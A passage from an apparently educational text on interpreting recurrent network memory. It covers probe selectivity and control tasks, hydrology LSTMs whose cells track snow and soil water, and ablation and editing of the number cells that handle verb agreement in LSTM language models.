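Hupkes and colleagues used a linear probe because a more powerful one might do the arithmetic that they were testing for in the GRU. If the GRU merely stored the symbols it had read, a powerful enough probe could compute the results of both strategies from them, and both would appear to fit even though the GRU had computed neither. The researchers also warned that probing gates would probably require a more complex model, because a gate affects the network only through multiplication and a nonlinear function, and that such a model might find information the network never uses.

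Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the problem. They studied ELMo, a language model whose LSTM layers read text in both directions. Probes predicted a word's part of speech from ELMo's states with about 97% accuracy. But most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe could recognise the word and memorise its usual label.

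In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label from the same 45 parts of speech, and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. They define selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
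|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real labels, but it was much better at memorising random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about grammar in ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 hardly affected accuracy on the real task and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, a popular way to restrain neural networks by switching off random units during training, did not reliably help.

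On a harder task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The simplest probe, which compares pairs of words, scored 89.0% on this task and 82.4% on a control task that replaced the grammar with a random rule. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so it learned the random rule slightly better than the grammar.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, so the probe relies less on grammar there. They also ran ELMo's word vectors through an LSTM with random weights. A probe on its output was 96.3% accurate, close to both trained layers, but its selectivity was only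 20.6.

The same linear probe's control scores, found by subtracting selectivity from accuracy, are 75.7% on the untrained LSTM, 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second. The control score therefore depends on the states as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) similarly questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its new kind of probe reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it unselective, although other tests had indicated the opposite. Selectivity is better used as a warning about memorisation than as a measure of how much information a network holds.

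### Choosing the right comparison

Random labels attached to words test whether a probe is just recognising the word, but probes for other quantities can use other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning give a successful result when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and fitted control probes to them, and all 50 real probes beat their controls. A probe for bracket depth in an LSTM needs a similar check, because depth tends to be highest in the middle of an expression.

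When the quantity is a number, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) compares errors instead of accuracies:

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real values}}{\text{error on shuffled values}}$$

A probe with an error of 2 on the real values and 8 on shuffled ones has an error reduction of 0.75. But shuffling every value independently leaves the probe no rule to memorise, so this test is easier to pass than Hewitt and Liang's.

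Another control is to run the same probes on an untrained network. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) did this for a network that designs molecules. Linear probes could read many chemical properties from the trained network's states, but they could read all of them essentially as well from a network with random weights. For drug-likeness, the scores differed by no more than 0.005. The properties were readable because of the network's design and the way it received the molecules, not its training.

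This control matters especially for input-history decoders, because even an untrained LSTM carries traces of recent inputs. Its update rule mixes them into the state whatever the weights are. Koppula and colleagues compared trained networks with one another and with a model that uses only the last few characters, but not with an untrained LSTM. Their grids can therefore show how two trained networks differ, but not how much of the recall is due to training.

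Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why random networks do so well. A large set of random functions of the input usually contains some weighted sum that comes close to the quantity of interest. In their simulation with two underlying variables, a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from an untrained network of about 100 units. They recommend also fitting the reverse model, which predicts the state $s$ from the quantity $y$:

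$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s - (Ay + m)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s - \mathbb{E}[s]\rVert^2}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average, and $A$ and $m$ are the fitted weights and constants. The score is the share of the state's variation that the quantity accounts for. With 1,024 units, the score was about 0.2 for the random network and 0.99 for one trained with a penalty on large weights, although the ordinary probe was nearly perfect on both. In an LSTM, a quantity with a low reverse score could still be important. If a memory held ten unrelated facts of equal size, each would account for only a tenth of the variation.

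Researchers still disagree about how powerful a probe should be. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), some prefer the simplest probe, so that success reflects the network's state, while others prefer the most powerful one, because a weak probe underestimates the information in that state. An experiment in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) shows how much this choice can affect the result. The researchers took a set of network states and removed everything they could predict linearly from a material's chemical composition. They then probed for average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. A linear probe explained none of its variation, but a more flexible model explained 68% to 95%, because it could reconstruct the mass from nonlinear traces that the removal had left behind.

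In other cases, the choice between linear and nonlinear probes hardly matters. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes beat linear ones by less than one percentage point on average on a recurrent network that solves Sudoku puzzles. Probes could read task variables from both of the network's two states, even though experiments that altered the states indicated that they play different roles. A successful probe shows that information is available, but not that the network uses it.

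### When a probe fails

Information can be present even when a linear probe fails to find it. Suppose two cells each hold 1 or -1, and we want to know whether they agree. Their values determine the answer, but a linear probe cannot read it. To be positive for (1, 1) and (-1, -1), the probe needs $w_1 + w_2 + b > 0$ and $-w_1 - w_2 + b > 0$, and adding these gives $b > 0$. To be negative for (1, -1) and (-1, 1), it needs $b < 0$ by the same argument. A probe with one hidden layer can read the answer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a real example from language, 2021 work in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

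A probe may also fail because the researcher recorded the network's state at the wrong point. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a negative result applies only to the point where the state was recorded. In an LSTM, a probe on the cell state may succeed even when one on the hidden state fails, because a closed output gate or the tanh can hide what a cell holds.

A probe can fail because there is too little data. Hai and Li (2026) studied probes for gender in language models in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* When every sentence contained a gendered word, the probe scored a perfect 1.0, where 0.5 is guessing. When about seven in ten sentences contained no such word, the score fell to 0.70. With only a hundred sentences and even fewer gendered words, the same model gave a score of 0.55, indistinguishable from guessing. They calculate that the smallest detectable share of informative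 sentences shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many sentences. Below that limit, they recommend reporting that the test was too weak, not that the model is unbiased.

Finally, the network may have changed how it stores the information. Conrad and colleagues studied what happens to the drone's memory when a pilot or safety system takes over and then hands back control. Probes fitted to uninterrupted flights did worse after an interruption, which could mean either that the LSTM had lost information or that it now held the same information in a different combination of cells. To find out which, they also fitted new probes to the interrupted flights and compared each kind of flight using its own probe.

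## How does the task decide what the memory can be compared with?

A probe needs a correct value for every time step, and the task determines where those values can come from. Hupkes and colleagues could calculate the running total when they studied networks that solve bracketed sums. Researchers who study LSTMs that predict river flow can't calculate the water in the soil of a whole river valley this way, so they rely on estimates from other models.

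| Task | One time step | How to display a cell's value | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A character or word | Colour the text | Quotation marks, brackets, line length, parts of speech |
| Handwriting | A short segment of a pen stroke | Colour the stroke | The pen's direction, position and lifts |
| Proteins | One amino acid | Colour a model of the folded protein | The protein's known structure |
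| River flow | One day | Plot a curve above the weather record | Estimates of snow, soil moisture and groundwater |

For text and handwriting, a program can calculate most of these quantities exactly from the input. The structure of a protein usually comes from laboratory measurements that the network never receives. The estimates of snow and soil water contain errors, so if a memory cell disagrees with them, either could be wrong.

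### Pen strokes and folded proteins

Handwriting gives the most picture-like display of an LSTM cell, because the input is already a drawing. In *Four Experiments in Handwriting with a Neural Network*, Carter, Ha and colleagues (2016) studied an LSTM with 500 cells that generates handwriting one short line segment at a time. They coloured each segment of a sample by the value of one cell. They also showed all the cells in a grid, with a row for each cell and a column for each segment.

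The rows of such a grid have no natural order, so Carter and colleagues used t-SNE to place cells that behaved similarly next to each other. They first flipped the sign of every mostly negative cell, because a cell's sign is arbitrary. In the sorted grid, about 60 neighbouring cells seemed to respond to slightly different directions and curvatures of the pen's path. Another group of about 70 seemed to respond to pen lifts, and one of these cells apparently predicted when the pen was about to leave the paper. Other cells followed the pen's horizontal or vertical position, and one appeared to track the position within a word.

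The position cells are better evidence of memory than the direction cells. A network of this type takes the pen's movements as input, so the current input already contains the direction, but the network has to add up past movements to track the position. Carter and colleagues judged the cells by eye and gave no correlations, although the pen's exact position is easy to calculate.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, in which some stretches coil into helices and others form flat sheets. In *Unified rational protein engineering with sequence-only deep representation learning*, Alley, Khimulya and colleagues (2019) trained a 1,900-unit multiplicative LSTM, the variant used in the study of Amazon reviews, to predict the next amino acid in about 24 million protein sequences. The hidden value of one unit had a correlation of 0.33 with helices and -0.35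 with sheets. The researchers coloured a model of the Lac repressor, a bacterial protein, by this unit's value and saw the same contrast between helices and sheets.

These correlations are modest. Squaring them shows that the unit accounts for only 11% or 12% of the variation. Choosing from 1,900 units also makes a chance match more likely, but the reported probabilities of such correlations arising by chance (below 0.00001 and 0.000002) stay below 0.02 even when multiplied by 1,900. The unit also picked out the helices in a protein designed from scratch, a kind that is rare in the training data. A perfect match is unlikely because the network reads the chain from one end, and the fold at any point also depends on amino acids it has not yet read.

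### Why river models have names for their memory

The catchment, or basin, of a river is the area of land that drains into it. Hydrologists predict a river's flow from the weather over its catchment, and most of their models keep track of water in several stores, such as snow, soil and groundwater. Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, write the general form of these models as

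$$S_t = f(x_t, S_{t-1}), \qquad y_t = g(x_t, S_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the weather on day $t$, $S_t$ is the amount of water in each store and $y_t$ is the flow. An LSTM has the same form, with the cell and hidden states in place of $S_t$. The difference is that hydrologists decide in advance what each store represents.

A snow store, for example, gains the day's snowfall and loses the day's melt. A memory cell could imitate this by keeping its forget gate near 1 in winter while the input gate and candidate value add each snowfall. In spring, a forget gate of 0.95 would remove 5% of the content per day, so half would be gone in about two weeks. A standard LSTM doesn't force any cell to work this way, but hydrology provides a precise hypothesis to test.

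### Snow and soil in two American basins

Kratzert and colleagues trained a separate LSTM for each of two basins in the United States. Each network had only 10 memory cells and predicted the day's river flow from 365 days of precipitation, solar radiation, vapour pressure, and minimum and maximum temperature. In one basin, 56% of the precipitation fell at temperatures below freezing, compared with none in the other. On years outside the training data, the networks scored 0.76 and 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow.

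The dataset had no measurements of snow, upper-soil water or groundwater, so Kratzert and colleagues took values from an established hydrological model. In both networks, several cells had average correlations above 0.5 with upper-soil water or groundwater, and often with both. The network for the snowy basin also had cells that followed the modelled snow. The groundwater correlations were stronger in the snow-free basin, although groundwater supplied 44% of its flow, compared with 66% in the snowy basin. The researchers could not explain this.

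Correlations between yearly cycles are easy to misread. *CustomLSTM*, a tutorial for a software library also called NeuralHydrology, shows how to record every state and gate of an LSTM over 365 days. In its example network of 20 cells, one cell closely follows the temperature. In a snowy basin, such a cell would also correlate with the snow store, even if it held no record of past snowfall, because snow builds up when it is cold.

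Kratzert and colleagues therefore also examined which inputs changed the cell that best matched the snow store. They applied integrated gradients, an attribution method explained in a later section, to one year of weather. Precipitation raised the cell's value and solar radiation lowered it, and the weather affected the cell only at temperatures around or below freezing. The value began to rise in October, when the temperature dropped, and fell again as the days warmed. A cell that only followed the temperature would not respond to precipitation like this. The result is therefore better evidence of a snow store than the correlation, although it comes from a single example.

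The researchers used the same method to estimate how far back the network's memory reached. For each prediction, they added up the contributions of the five weather variables on each day. They then found the earliest day on which this total differed from the previous day's by more than 0.002, and counted the days from then to the prediction.

In the snowy basin, the count was below about 10 to 20 days in summer and early autumn. It rose through the winter, stayed at 140 to 150 days during the main snowmelt from about April to early June, and then dropped sharply. Counting back 140 to 150 days from the start of the melt leads to November, around when snow begins to accumulate.

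The snow-free basin had similarly short counts in summer, but they also rose to about 120 days during the wet season. A long memory is therefore not specific to snow, and the clearer difference is the long plateau during the melt. The exact counts depend on the threshold, which the researchers chose to exclude noise. A fixed threshold also tends to give a low count in a season when all the contributions are small.

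### One network for 669 British catchments

In *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on a much larger scale. They trained one LSTM with 64 cells to predict river flow in 669 British catchments. Its inputs were precipitation, temperature, potential evapotranspiration (how much water the air could take up from wet ground and plants) and 21 fixed properties of each catchment, such as soil type. The network received no data on snow depth or soil moisture.

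Lees and colleagues fitted linear probes to the cell state, with one set of weights for all the catchments. The target values came from ERA5-Land, a global dataset that a land-surface model calculates from past weather. They fitted a separate probe for each of its four soil layers. They also ran two controls, refitting the probes each time. In one, they paired each catchment's cell states with the soil moisture of a different catchment. In the other, they shifted the network's data by 180 days. The table gives the median correlation across catchments.

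| Soil depth | Main result | Control study, unaltered data | Different catchment | Shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The correlations with the wrong catchment are still high because British catchments tend to get wet and dry out together. In the second layer, the wrong catchment's cell states account for 58% of the variation in soil moisture, compared with 81% for the right catchment's. Much of the correlation with the right catchment therefore reflects weather shared across the country, and the gap between the two figures is the evidence that the cell states also hold local information.

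The time shift tests whether the cell state reflects more than the season. Moving a smooth yearly cycle by half a year turns it upside down, and a refitted probe can undo that by reversing its weights. If the probes had found only the season, their scores should have stayed about the same after the shift. The large drop, especially in the upper two layers, suggests that the cell state also reflects the particular weather of each year.

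Neither control measures how much of the result depends on training. Testing that would require applying the same probes to an untrained LSTM, whose state still carries traces of recent weather that might predict much of the soil moisture.

Lees and colleagues fitted a snow probe to the 33 catchments where more than 5% of precipitation falls as snow. The median correlation was 0.84. They interpreted this as explaining 84% of the variation in snow depth, but a correlation of 0.84 explains about 71%, which is its square. The soil correlations must also be squared, and only the second soil layer then reaches the $R^2 > 0.8$ given in the paper's abstract.

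When the researchers fitted the snow probe to all 669 catchments, every weight became zero, so it detected nothing. The LSTM was unchanged, but snow mattered in only 5% of the catchments, so tracking it reduced the probe's total error too little to outweigh the penalty on its weights. If they had tried only this version, they might have concluded that the network ignores snow.

The soil probes followed changes over time much better than they predicted how wet a catchment was on average. A linear probe uses the same constant for every catchment, so its predictions varied around the British average even in unusually dry or wet places. Correlation does not penalise this error. A small nonlinear probe removed much of it, which suggests the average level is also present in the cell state. Alternatively, the nonlinear probe may have identified catchments from traces of the 21 fixed facts and learned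 how wet each one usually was.

### Comparing one model with another

In both river studies, the values treated as correct came from another model. A high correlation shows that the LSTM and the other model process the weather in similar ways, but both could be wrong about the actual soil. Lees and colleagues also fitted a probe to satellite estimates of soil moisture, with a median correlation of 0.64. The satellite estimates themselves had a median correlation of only 0.50 with ERA5-Land, so the probe's lower score reflects the disagreement between the datasets as much as it reflects the LSTM.

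Probes can also find only what researchers already know to look for. Lees and colleagues point out that most conventional models include snow and soil moisture, so these are unlikely to explain why LSTMs predict river flow more accurately. The advantage may come from how the network combines these stores, or from something else in its memory, such as the effects of reservoirs and water extraction. Researchers would need records of reservoir management to probe for it.

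Simulating a material gives exact values for everything the simulation calculates, so the targets are not uncertain. Guevara Garban, Chemisky and colleagues (2027), in *Non-linear mechanical field reconstruction coupling recurrent neural networks*, trained a two-layer LSTM on a simulated plate with a hole. At each step, the LSTM received the plate's average strain (how far it had stretched or sheared) and predicted the average stress (the internal force per unit area). The LSTM needs memory for this because the material can deform permanently, so the same strain can produce different stresses depending on what happened before.

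Classical theory describes this history with internal variables, such as the total permanent deformation so far, which grows while the material is deforming permanently and otherwise stays constant. Most of the LSTM's 64 hidden units did not follow this pattern. Some stayed active throughout a sequence, while others reacted briefly when the direction of loading changed. Guevara Garban and colleagues suggest that the units mix quickly changing quantities, such as stress, with a record of permanent changes, but they could not identify the mixture. The network still predicted stress with an error of about 3% on sequences twice as long as those in training.

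The classical variables may still be present, because the researchers looked at the hidden state, not the cell state, and did not fit probes. They found that two weighted combinations of the 64 units account for about 88% of the variation in the hidden state, so much of the information must be spread over many units. A probe could test whether some combination of units follows the total permanent deformation. There may be no single right target, though, since the deformation around a hole varies from point to point and the LSTM receives only averages.

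### Networks with built-in stores

Another approach gives the memory a physical meaning before training. According to *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics* (2025), LSTMs have become the dominant models for predicting river flow across whole regions, but neither analysing them after training nor adding physical constraints has resolved the trade-off between accuracy and physical interpretability.

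A mass-conserving LSTM, a design from 2021, treats the content of each cell as an amount of water. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, use this form for the faster of their network's two kinds of store:

$$m_t = R\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,p_t, \qquad c_t = (1 - o_t) \odot m_t, \qquad q_t = o_t \odot m_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the day's precipitation. The input gates add up to 1, so they divide the precipitation among the cells without creating or losing any. The matrix $R$ moves water between cells without changing the total. The output gate then splits the contents $m_t$ into the water that leaves, $q_t$, and the water that stays, $c_t$. If a cell holds 20 mm, receives 5 mm and has an output gate of 0.2, it releases 5 mm and keeps 20 mm. In a standard LSTM, by contrast, opening the output gate removes nothing from the cell.

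Some precipitation never reaches the river, so one cell's outflow, called the trash cell flux, leaves the system. This flux is meant to represent evaporation and other losses.

Wang and colleagues gave each square of a four-kilometre grid its own stores and trained the network only on river flow, measured at two gauges in a snowy Colorado watershed. Averaged over the watershed, the stores had correlations of up to 0.8 with satellite-based estimates of soil moisture. The spatial patterns matched less well, and the wettest places often differed, although the satellite estimates have a coarser grid and are less reliable under snow.

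The stores did not track snow well. The trash cell flux peaked around February, while the snowpack kept growing until about April. The flux almost stopped in summer, when evaporation in the mountains increases. Its monthly correlation with precipitation was above 0.9, but its correlation with evaporation was weak or negative. The network was apparently discarding winter snow instead of keeping it for the spring melt.

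A second version of the network could also add water that had not come from precipitation. It did so mainly in May and June, which partly made up for the missing meltwater. This version predicted the flow at the watershed's outlet better than the first, scoring 0.81 against 0.76 on Kratzert and colleagues' scale, so better predictions did not require a better snow store.

The set-up may explain part of the failure, because the strict version read only 60 days of weather for each prediction and started with empty stores, so it could not have carried December's snow into June. But the second version read 180 days, enough to reach back from June to December, and it also discarded water in winter.

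*Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (Wang and Gupta, 2026) examined how many stores a network needs. Separate networks were trained for each of 513 American catchments, with one to five stores or LSTM cells. On a score where 1 is perfect, the median rose from 0.83 with one to 0.89 with two, but only to 0.90 with five. For LSTMs alone, it rose from 0.81 to about 0.88 with a second cell and changed little after that. It is therefore unsurprising that several cells follow the same store in a network with 10 cells for one basin.

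They also compared more flexible networks with models that used the same parts but fixed the connection between the snow and soil stores. The two approaches led to the same number of stores in about 75% of catchments but the same detailed design in only 34%, so different arrangements of stores can predict a river's flow about equally well. Wang and Gupta warn that a unit labelled "snow" may take on another role when the model is trained only to predict flow accurately, even if the unit conserves water perfectly.

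*A Gated Catchment Hydrology Model (GCHM) for Physically-Interpretable Rainfall-Evapotranspiration-Runoff Simulation* (Jawad, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with more of its structure specified in advance. It has five stores, for water on leaves, snow, upper soil, groundwater and the stream, with fixed connections between them. Training determines only how the gates respond to conditions. In 50 American catchments, the model predicted flow competitively, and its gates behaved plausibly for snowmelt and seepage into the ground.

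Jawad and colleagues conclude that a model for all types of catchment needs at least five stores, but Wang and Gupta got nearly all the accuracy from two. Both results can hold if the flow record alone cannot distinguish five stores and the remaining distinctions come from the hydrologists' design. Confirming those distinctions would then require data other than flow, such as the independent snow observations that Jawad and colleagues compared with their snow store.

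## Does the network use what its cells contain?

A memory cell can track a quantity perfectly without affecting the network's output. Suppose a cell holds 0.9 inside every quotation, but every weight applied to its output is 0. Coloured text and probes would both pick out this cell, but removing it would not change the network's predictions. To test whether a network relies on a cell, researchers change the cell's value and see whether the network's output changes.

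De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, write such a change as

$$\hat{h}_t = (1 - m) \odot h_t + m \odot b$$

where $m$ is 1 for each cell to change and 0 for the others, and $b$ holds the new values. Ablation sets the chosen cells to 0 or another fixed value, and tests whether the network needs them. State editing sets them to values that should produce a particular change in the output, as when Radford and colleagues held their sentiment unit at 1 or -1.

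In an LSTM, setting a cell's hidden value to 0 for one step is like closing its output gate and leaves the cell's content intact, while setting the cell state to 0 erases that content.

### Two cells for singular and plural

In "the boy near the cars greets", the verb has to match "boy", although the plural "cars" is closer. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for the cells that carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural. They studied a language model with two layers of 650 cells each, trained only to predict the next word of Wikipedia text.

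The researchers generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They counted an answer as correct if the network gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. Then they fixed each of the 1,300 cells at 0, one at a time, and repeated the test.

| Sentence | Intact network | Without cell 988 | Without cell 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
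| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 54.2% | Small change |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | Small change | 48.0% |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | Small change | Small change |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | Small change | 78.3% |

(A small change is a drop of less than 10%.)

Only two cells, 988 and 776, consistently brought accuracy on the harder sentences close to guessing when removed. Both are in the second layer. With 600 sentences, accuracy varies by chance by only about two percentage points, so drops this large are not flukes from testing 1,300 cells. Cell 988 mattered only for singular subjects and cell 776 only for plural ones.

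On a collection of natural sentences, removing cell 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing cell 988, the singular cell, made little difference. The researchers would have missed cell 988 if they had tested only on those sentences.

### What the gates do at each word

Lakretz and colleagues worked out how the gates of a singular cell should behave, then compared this with how the gates actually behaved. The table shows the ideal behaviour, with -0.9 as an example value for "singular".

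| Word | Input gate | Forget gate | Output gate | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | any | any | any | old content |
| boy | 1 | 0 | any | -0.9 |
| near | 0 | 1 | any | -0.9 |
| the | 0 | 1 | any | -0.9 |
| cars | 0 | 1 | 1 | -0.9 |

Like the hand-set quotation cell from the first section, this cell stores a value at "boy" and holds it, so "cars" cannot overwrite it. The output gate must open at "cars" because the network predicts the verb at that step. If the subject is plural, the input gate stays shut at the subject, and the cell's content is 0.

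The output layer's weights fit this scheme. Cell 988 has negative weights to singular verb forms, so its negative content raises their probability.

Averaged over all the sentences, the measured gates of both cells followed the ideal, cell 776 for plural subjects and cell 988 for singular ones. Lakretz and colleagues report one difference, that the input gate was still partly open at the word after the subject. They speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as "car dealers", where the second noun determines the verb form.

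The partly open gate might also explain why the content of cell 988 fell below -1. A single write to an empty cell cannot do that, because candidate values lie between -1 and 1. The cell must have kept some old content or added to its value more than once.

### Which other cells take part?

Removing cell 988 or 776 hardly affected easy sentences such as "the boy probably greets", so other cells must also carry grammatical number. To find out how, Lakretz and colleagues fitted a linear probe for number to the network without these two cells, as it read the subject. They then tested the probe on later words in sentences whose two nouns differed in number, using a score where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is always reversed. The score stayed fairly high up to the second "the", then fell to about 0 at the second noun, "cars". The other cells had switched to the number of the latest noun,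 while cells 988 and 776 still held the subject's.

The researchers found ten of these short-range cells in the second layer. Removing all ten hurt performance on easy sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten. The short-range cells probably also explain why the network doesn't need cell 988 for "the boy near the car greets", where the most recent noun, "car", is singular like "boy". Cells 988 and 776 nearly always held the correct number even when the network's verb was wrong, and the researchers suspect that the short-range cells interfered.

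The gates of cells 988 and 776 must also receive a signal for when to hold and when to update. Lakretz and colleagues looked for cells that track sentence depth, the number of grammatical phrases still unfinished at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth rises to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". A linear probe on the hidden state accounted for 85% of the variation in depth, in a sample chosen so that depth did not simply increase with position.

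Cell 1150 had one of the largest probe weights. Its value consistently rose between a subject and its verb and dropped right after the verb, even when a clause with its own verb came between them.

Cell 1150 also has unusually strong connections to the two number cells. Its weights to their forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 below it. While cell 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes the forget gates open and the input gates shut. When it turns negative after the verb, it does the opposite. The researchers could interpret these recurrent weights because they already knew what cell 1150 tracks.

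The weights show how cell 1150 can affect the gates, but the ablation results are less clear. Removing the group of depth-tracking cells lowered accuracy on most of the harder sentences significantly more than removing random groups of the same size. Removing cell 1150 alone did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance, so the number cells cannot depend on it entirely.

### A failure that the number cells predicted

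If a network has only one or two cells for holding grammatical number over a distance, it should fail when it has to hold the numbers of two nouns at once. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested this prediction on an Italian language model of the same design. An English equivalent of their hardest sentences is "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters". The network has to hold the number of "boy" until "knows" while also holding the number of "farmer" until "watches".

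The prediction is that the outer verb, "knows", should be fairly easy although it is farther from its subject, because the long-range cells are already holding the grammatical number of "boy". The inner verb, "watches", should be hard. If the inner subject is right next to its verb, as in "the farmer watches", the short-range cells should help. Handling two numbers in succession should also be easy, because the long-range cells can finish with one before storing the next.

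The network's errors followed this pattern. It was nearly perfect when the two numbers came in succession, and better than chance on the outer verb of nested sentences. On the inner verb of the hardest sentences, it did worse than chance when the two subjects differed in number, usually choosing the form that matched the outer subject. It made fewer errors and stayed above chance when the inner subject was next to its verb.

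The researchers also tested 61 Italian-speaking psychology students, who read sentences one word at a time and reported any errors. They too missed more errors on inner verbs than on outer ones. But even in the hardest sentences they did better than chance, though only just ($p = 0.028$), and separating the inner subject from its verb made no significant difference. The comparison is inexact because the students had to notice a wrong verb, whereas the researchers scored the network on which of two verb forms it gave the higher probability.

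A failure like this does not by itself show that a network has too few memory cells. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of four GPT-2 models on English versions of the nested sentences. These models are transformers, which rely on attention and have no memory cells. They were nearly perfect on the inner verb when it directly followed its subject, but fell below chance in one of the conditions with three extra words in between, while the English LSTM fell below chance in two. The evidence for the LSTM's mechanism therefore comes from the ablations and gate measurements together with the successful prediction.

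Newer language models do not have this weakness. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes experiments in which a model with 7 billion weights did at least as well as people on nested sentences after seeing two examples. A model with 70 billion weights did better than people on almost all of them.

### Correcting the memory with a probe

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) edited the memory of the same English network in *Under the Hood*, before the two number cells were known. They fitted probes that predict the verb's number from the hidden and cell states, and compared the probes' accuracy on sentences where the network later chose the right verb and sentences where it chose the wrong one. When the network chose the wrong verb, the probes were less accurate from the subject onwards, even before any misleading noun had appeared, so the network had apparently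 stored the number badly from the start.

The researchers therefore stopped the network just after the subject and corrected its state:

$$s \leftarrow s - \eta\, \frac{\partial E}{\partial s}$$

Here $s$ is the hidden or cell state of one layer, $E$ is the error of the probe's prediction and $\eta$ is the step size, which they set to 0.5. The update shifts the state in the direction that brings the probe's prediction closer to the correct number. The network then read the rest of the sentence normally.

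| Sentences | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| Nonsense versions with the same grammar | 70.7% | 75.6% |

After the correction, probes could still read the number more accurately later in the sentence, including from the gates, which the researchers had not changed directly. The network's predictions of other words hardly changed. This is evidence that the probes had found information the network uses, not just a pattern that happens to match the labels.

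The gains are small in absolute terms, however. The first increase is only three more correct answers out of 41 original sentences (from 32 to 35). The nonsense versions provide more evidence, with 18 more correct answers out of 369. The method also requires the correct grammatical number in advance, so it tests an explanation of the errors but could not fix them in ordinary use.

### Can editing a few cells change the output?

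Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted all the cells slightly. De Cao and colleagues instead searched the same network for the smallest set of cells, and the values to give them, that would reverse its choice of verb. By changing about three cells at every step, they reversed the choice in 99.3% of sentences. Their search selected cell 776 in all 25 runs and cell 988 in 44% of them. It also selected two first-layer cells, 79 and 498, in every run, although earlier ablations of one cell at a time had not identified them.

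De Cao and colleagues reversed 88.8% of the choices by changing the hidden values of five cells, all in the first layer, only at the subject. Cells 776 and 988 were not among them, which makes sense because changing a cell's hidden value for one step does not change its stored content. The researchers suggest that the first-layer cells set up the memory that other cells then hold.

Edits work less well in some other networks. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) changed individual units in LSTMs that translate from English, setting each to a value based on its average for the property they wanted, such as the present tense. In English-to-Spanish translation, changing one unit turned the past tense into the present in 67% of cases, and the present into the past in 49%. With five units, they could change grammatical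 number in only 37% of cases and gender in 21%. They suspect these two properties are spread over more units.

For information that is spread out, researchers can edit a combination of cells instead. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, did this with LSTMs and GRUs that read a series of symbols and then have to produce the same number of responses. Their method searches for a rotation $Q$ of the hidden state that puts the count into a few coordinates, which a matrix $D$ selects. It then copies those coordinates from one sequence into another:

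$$h_{\text{new}} = Q^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,Q\,h_{\text{target}} + D\,Q\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

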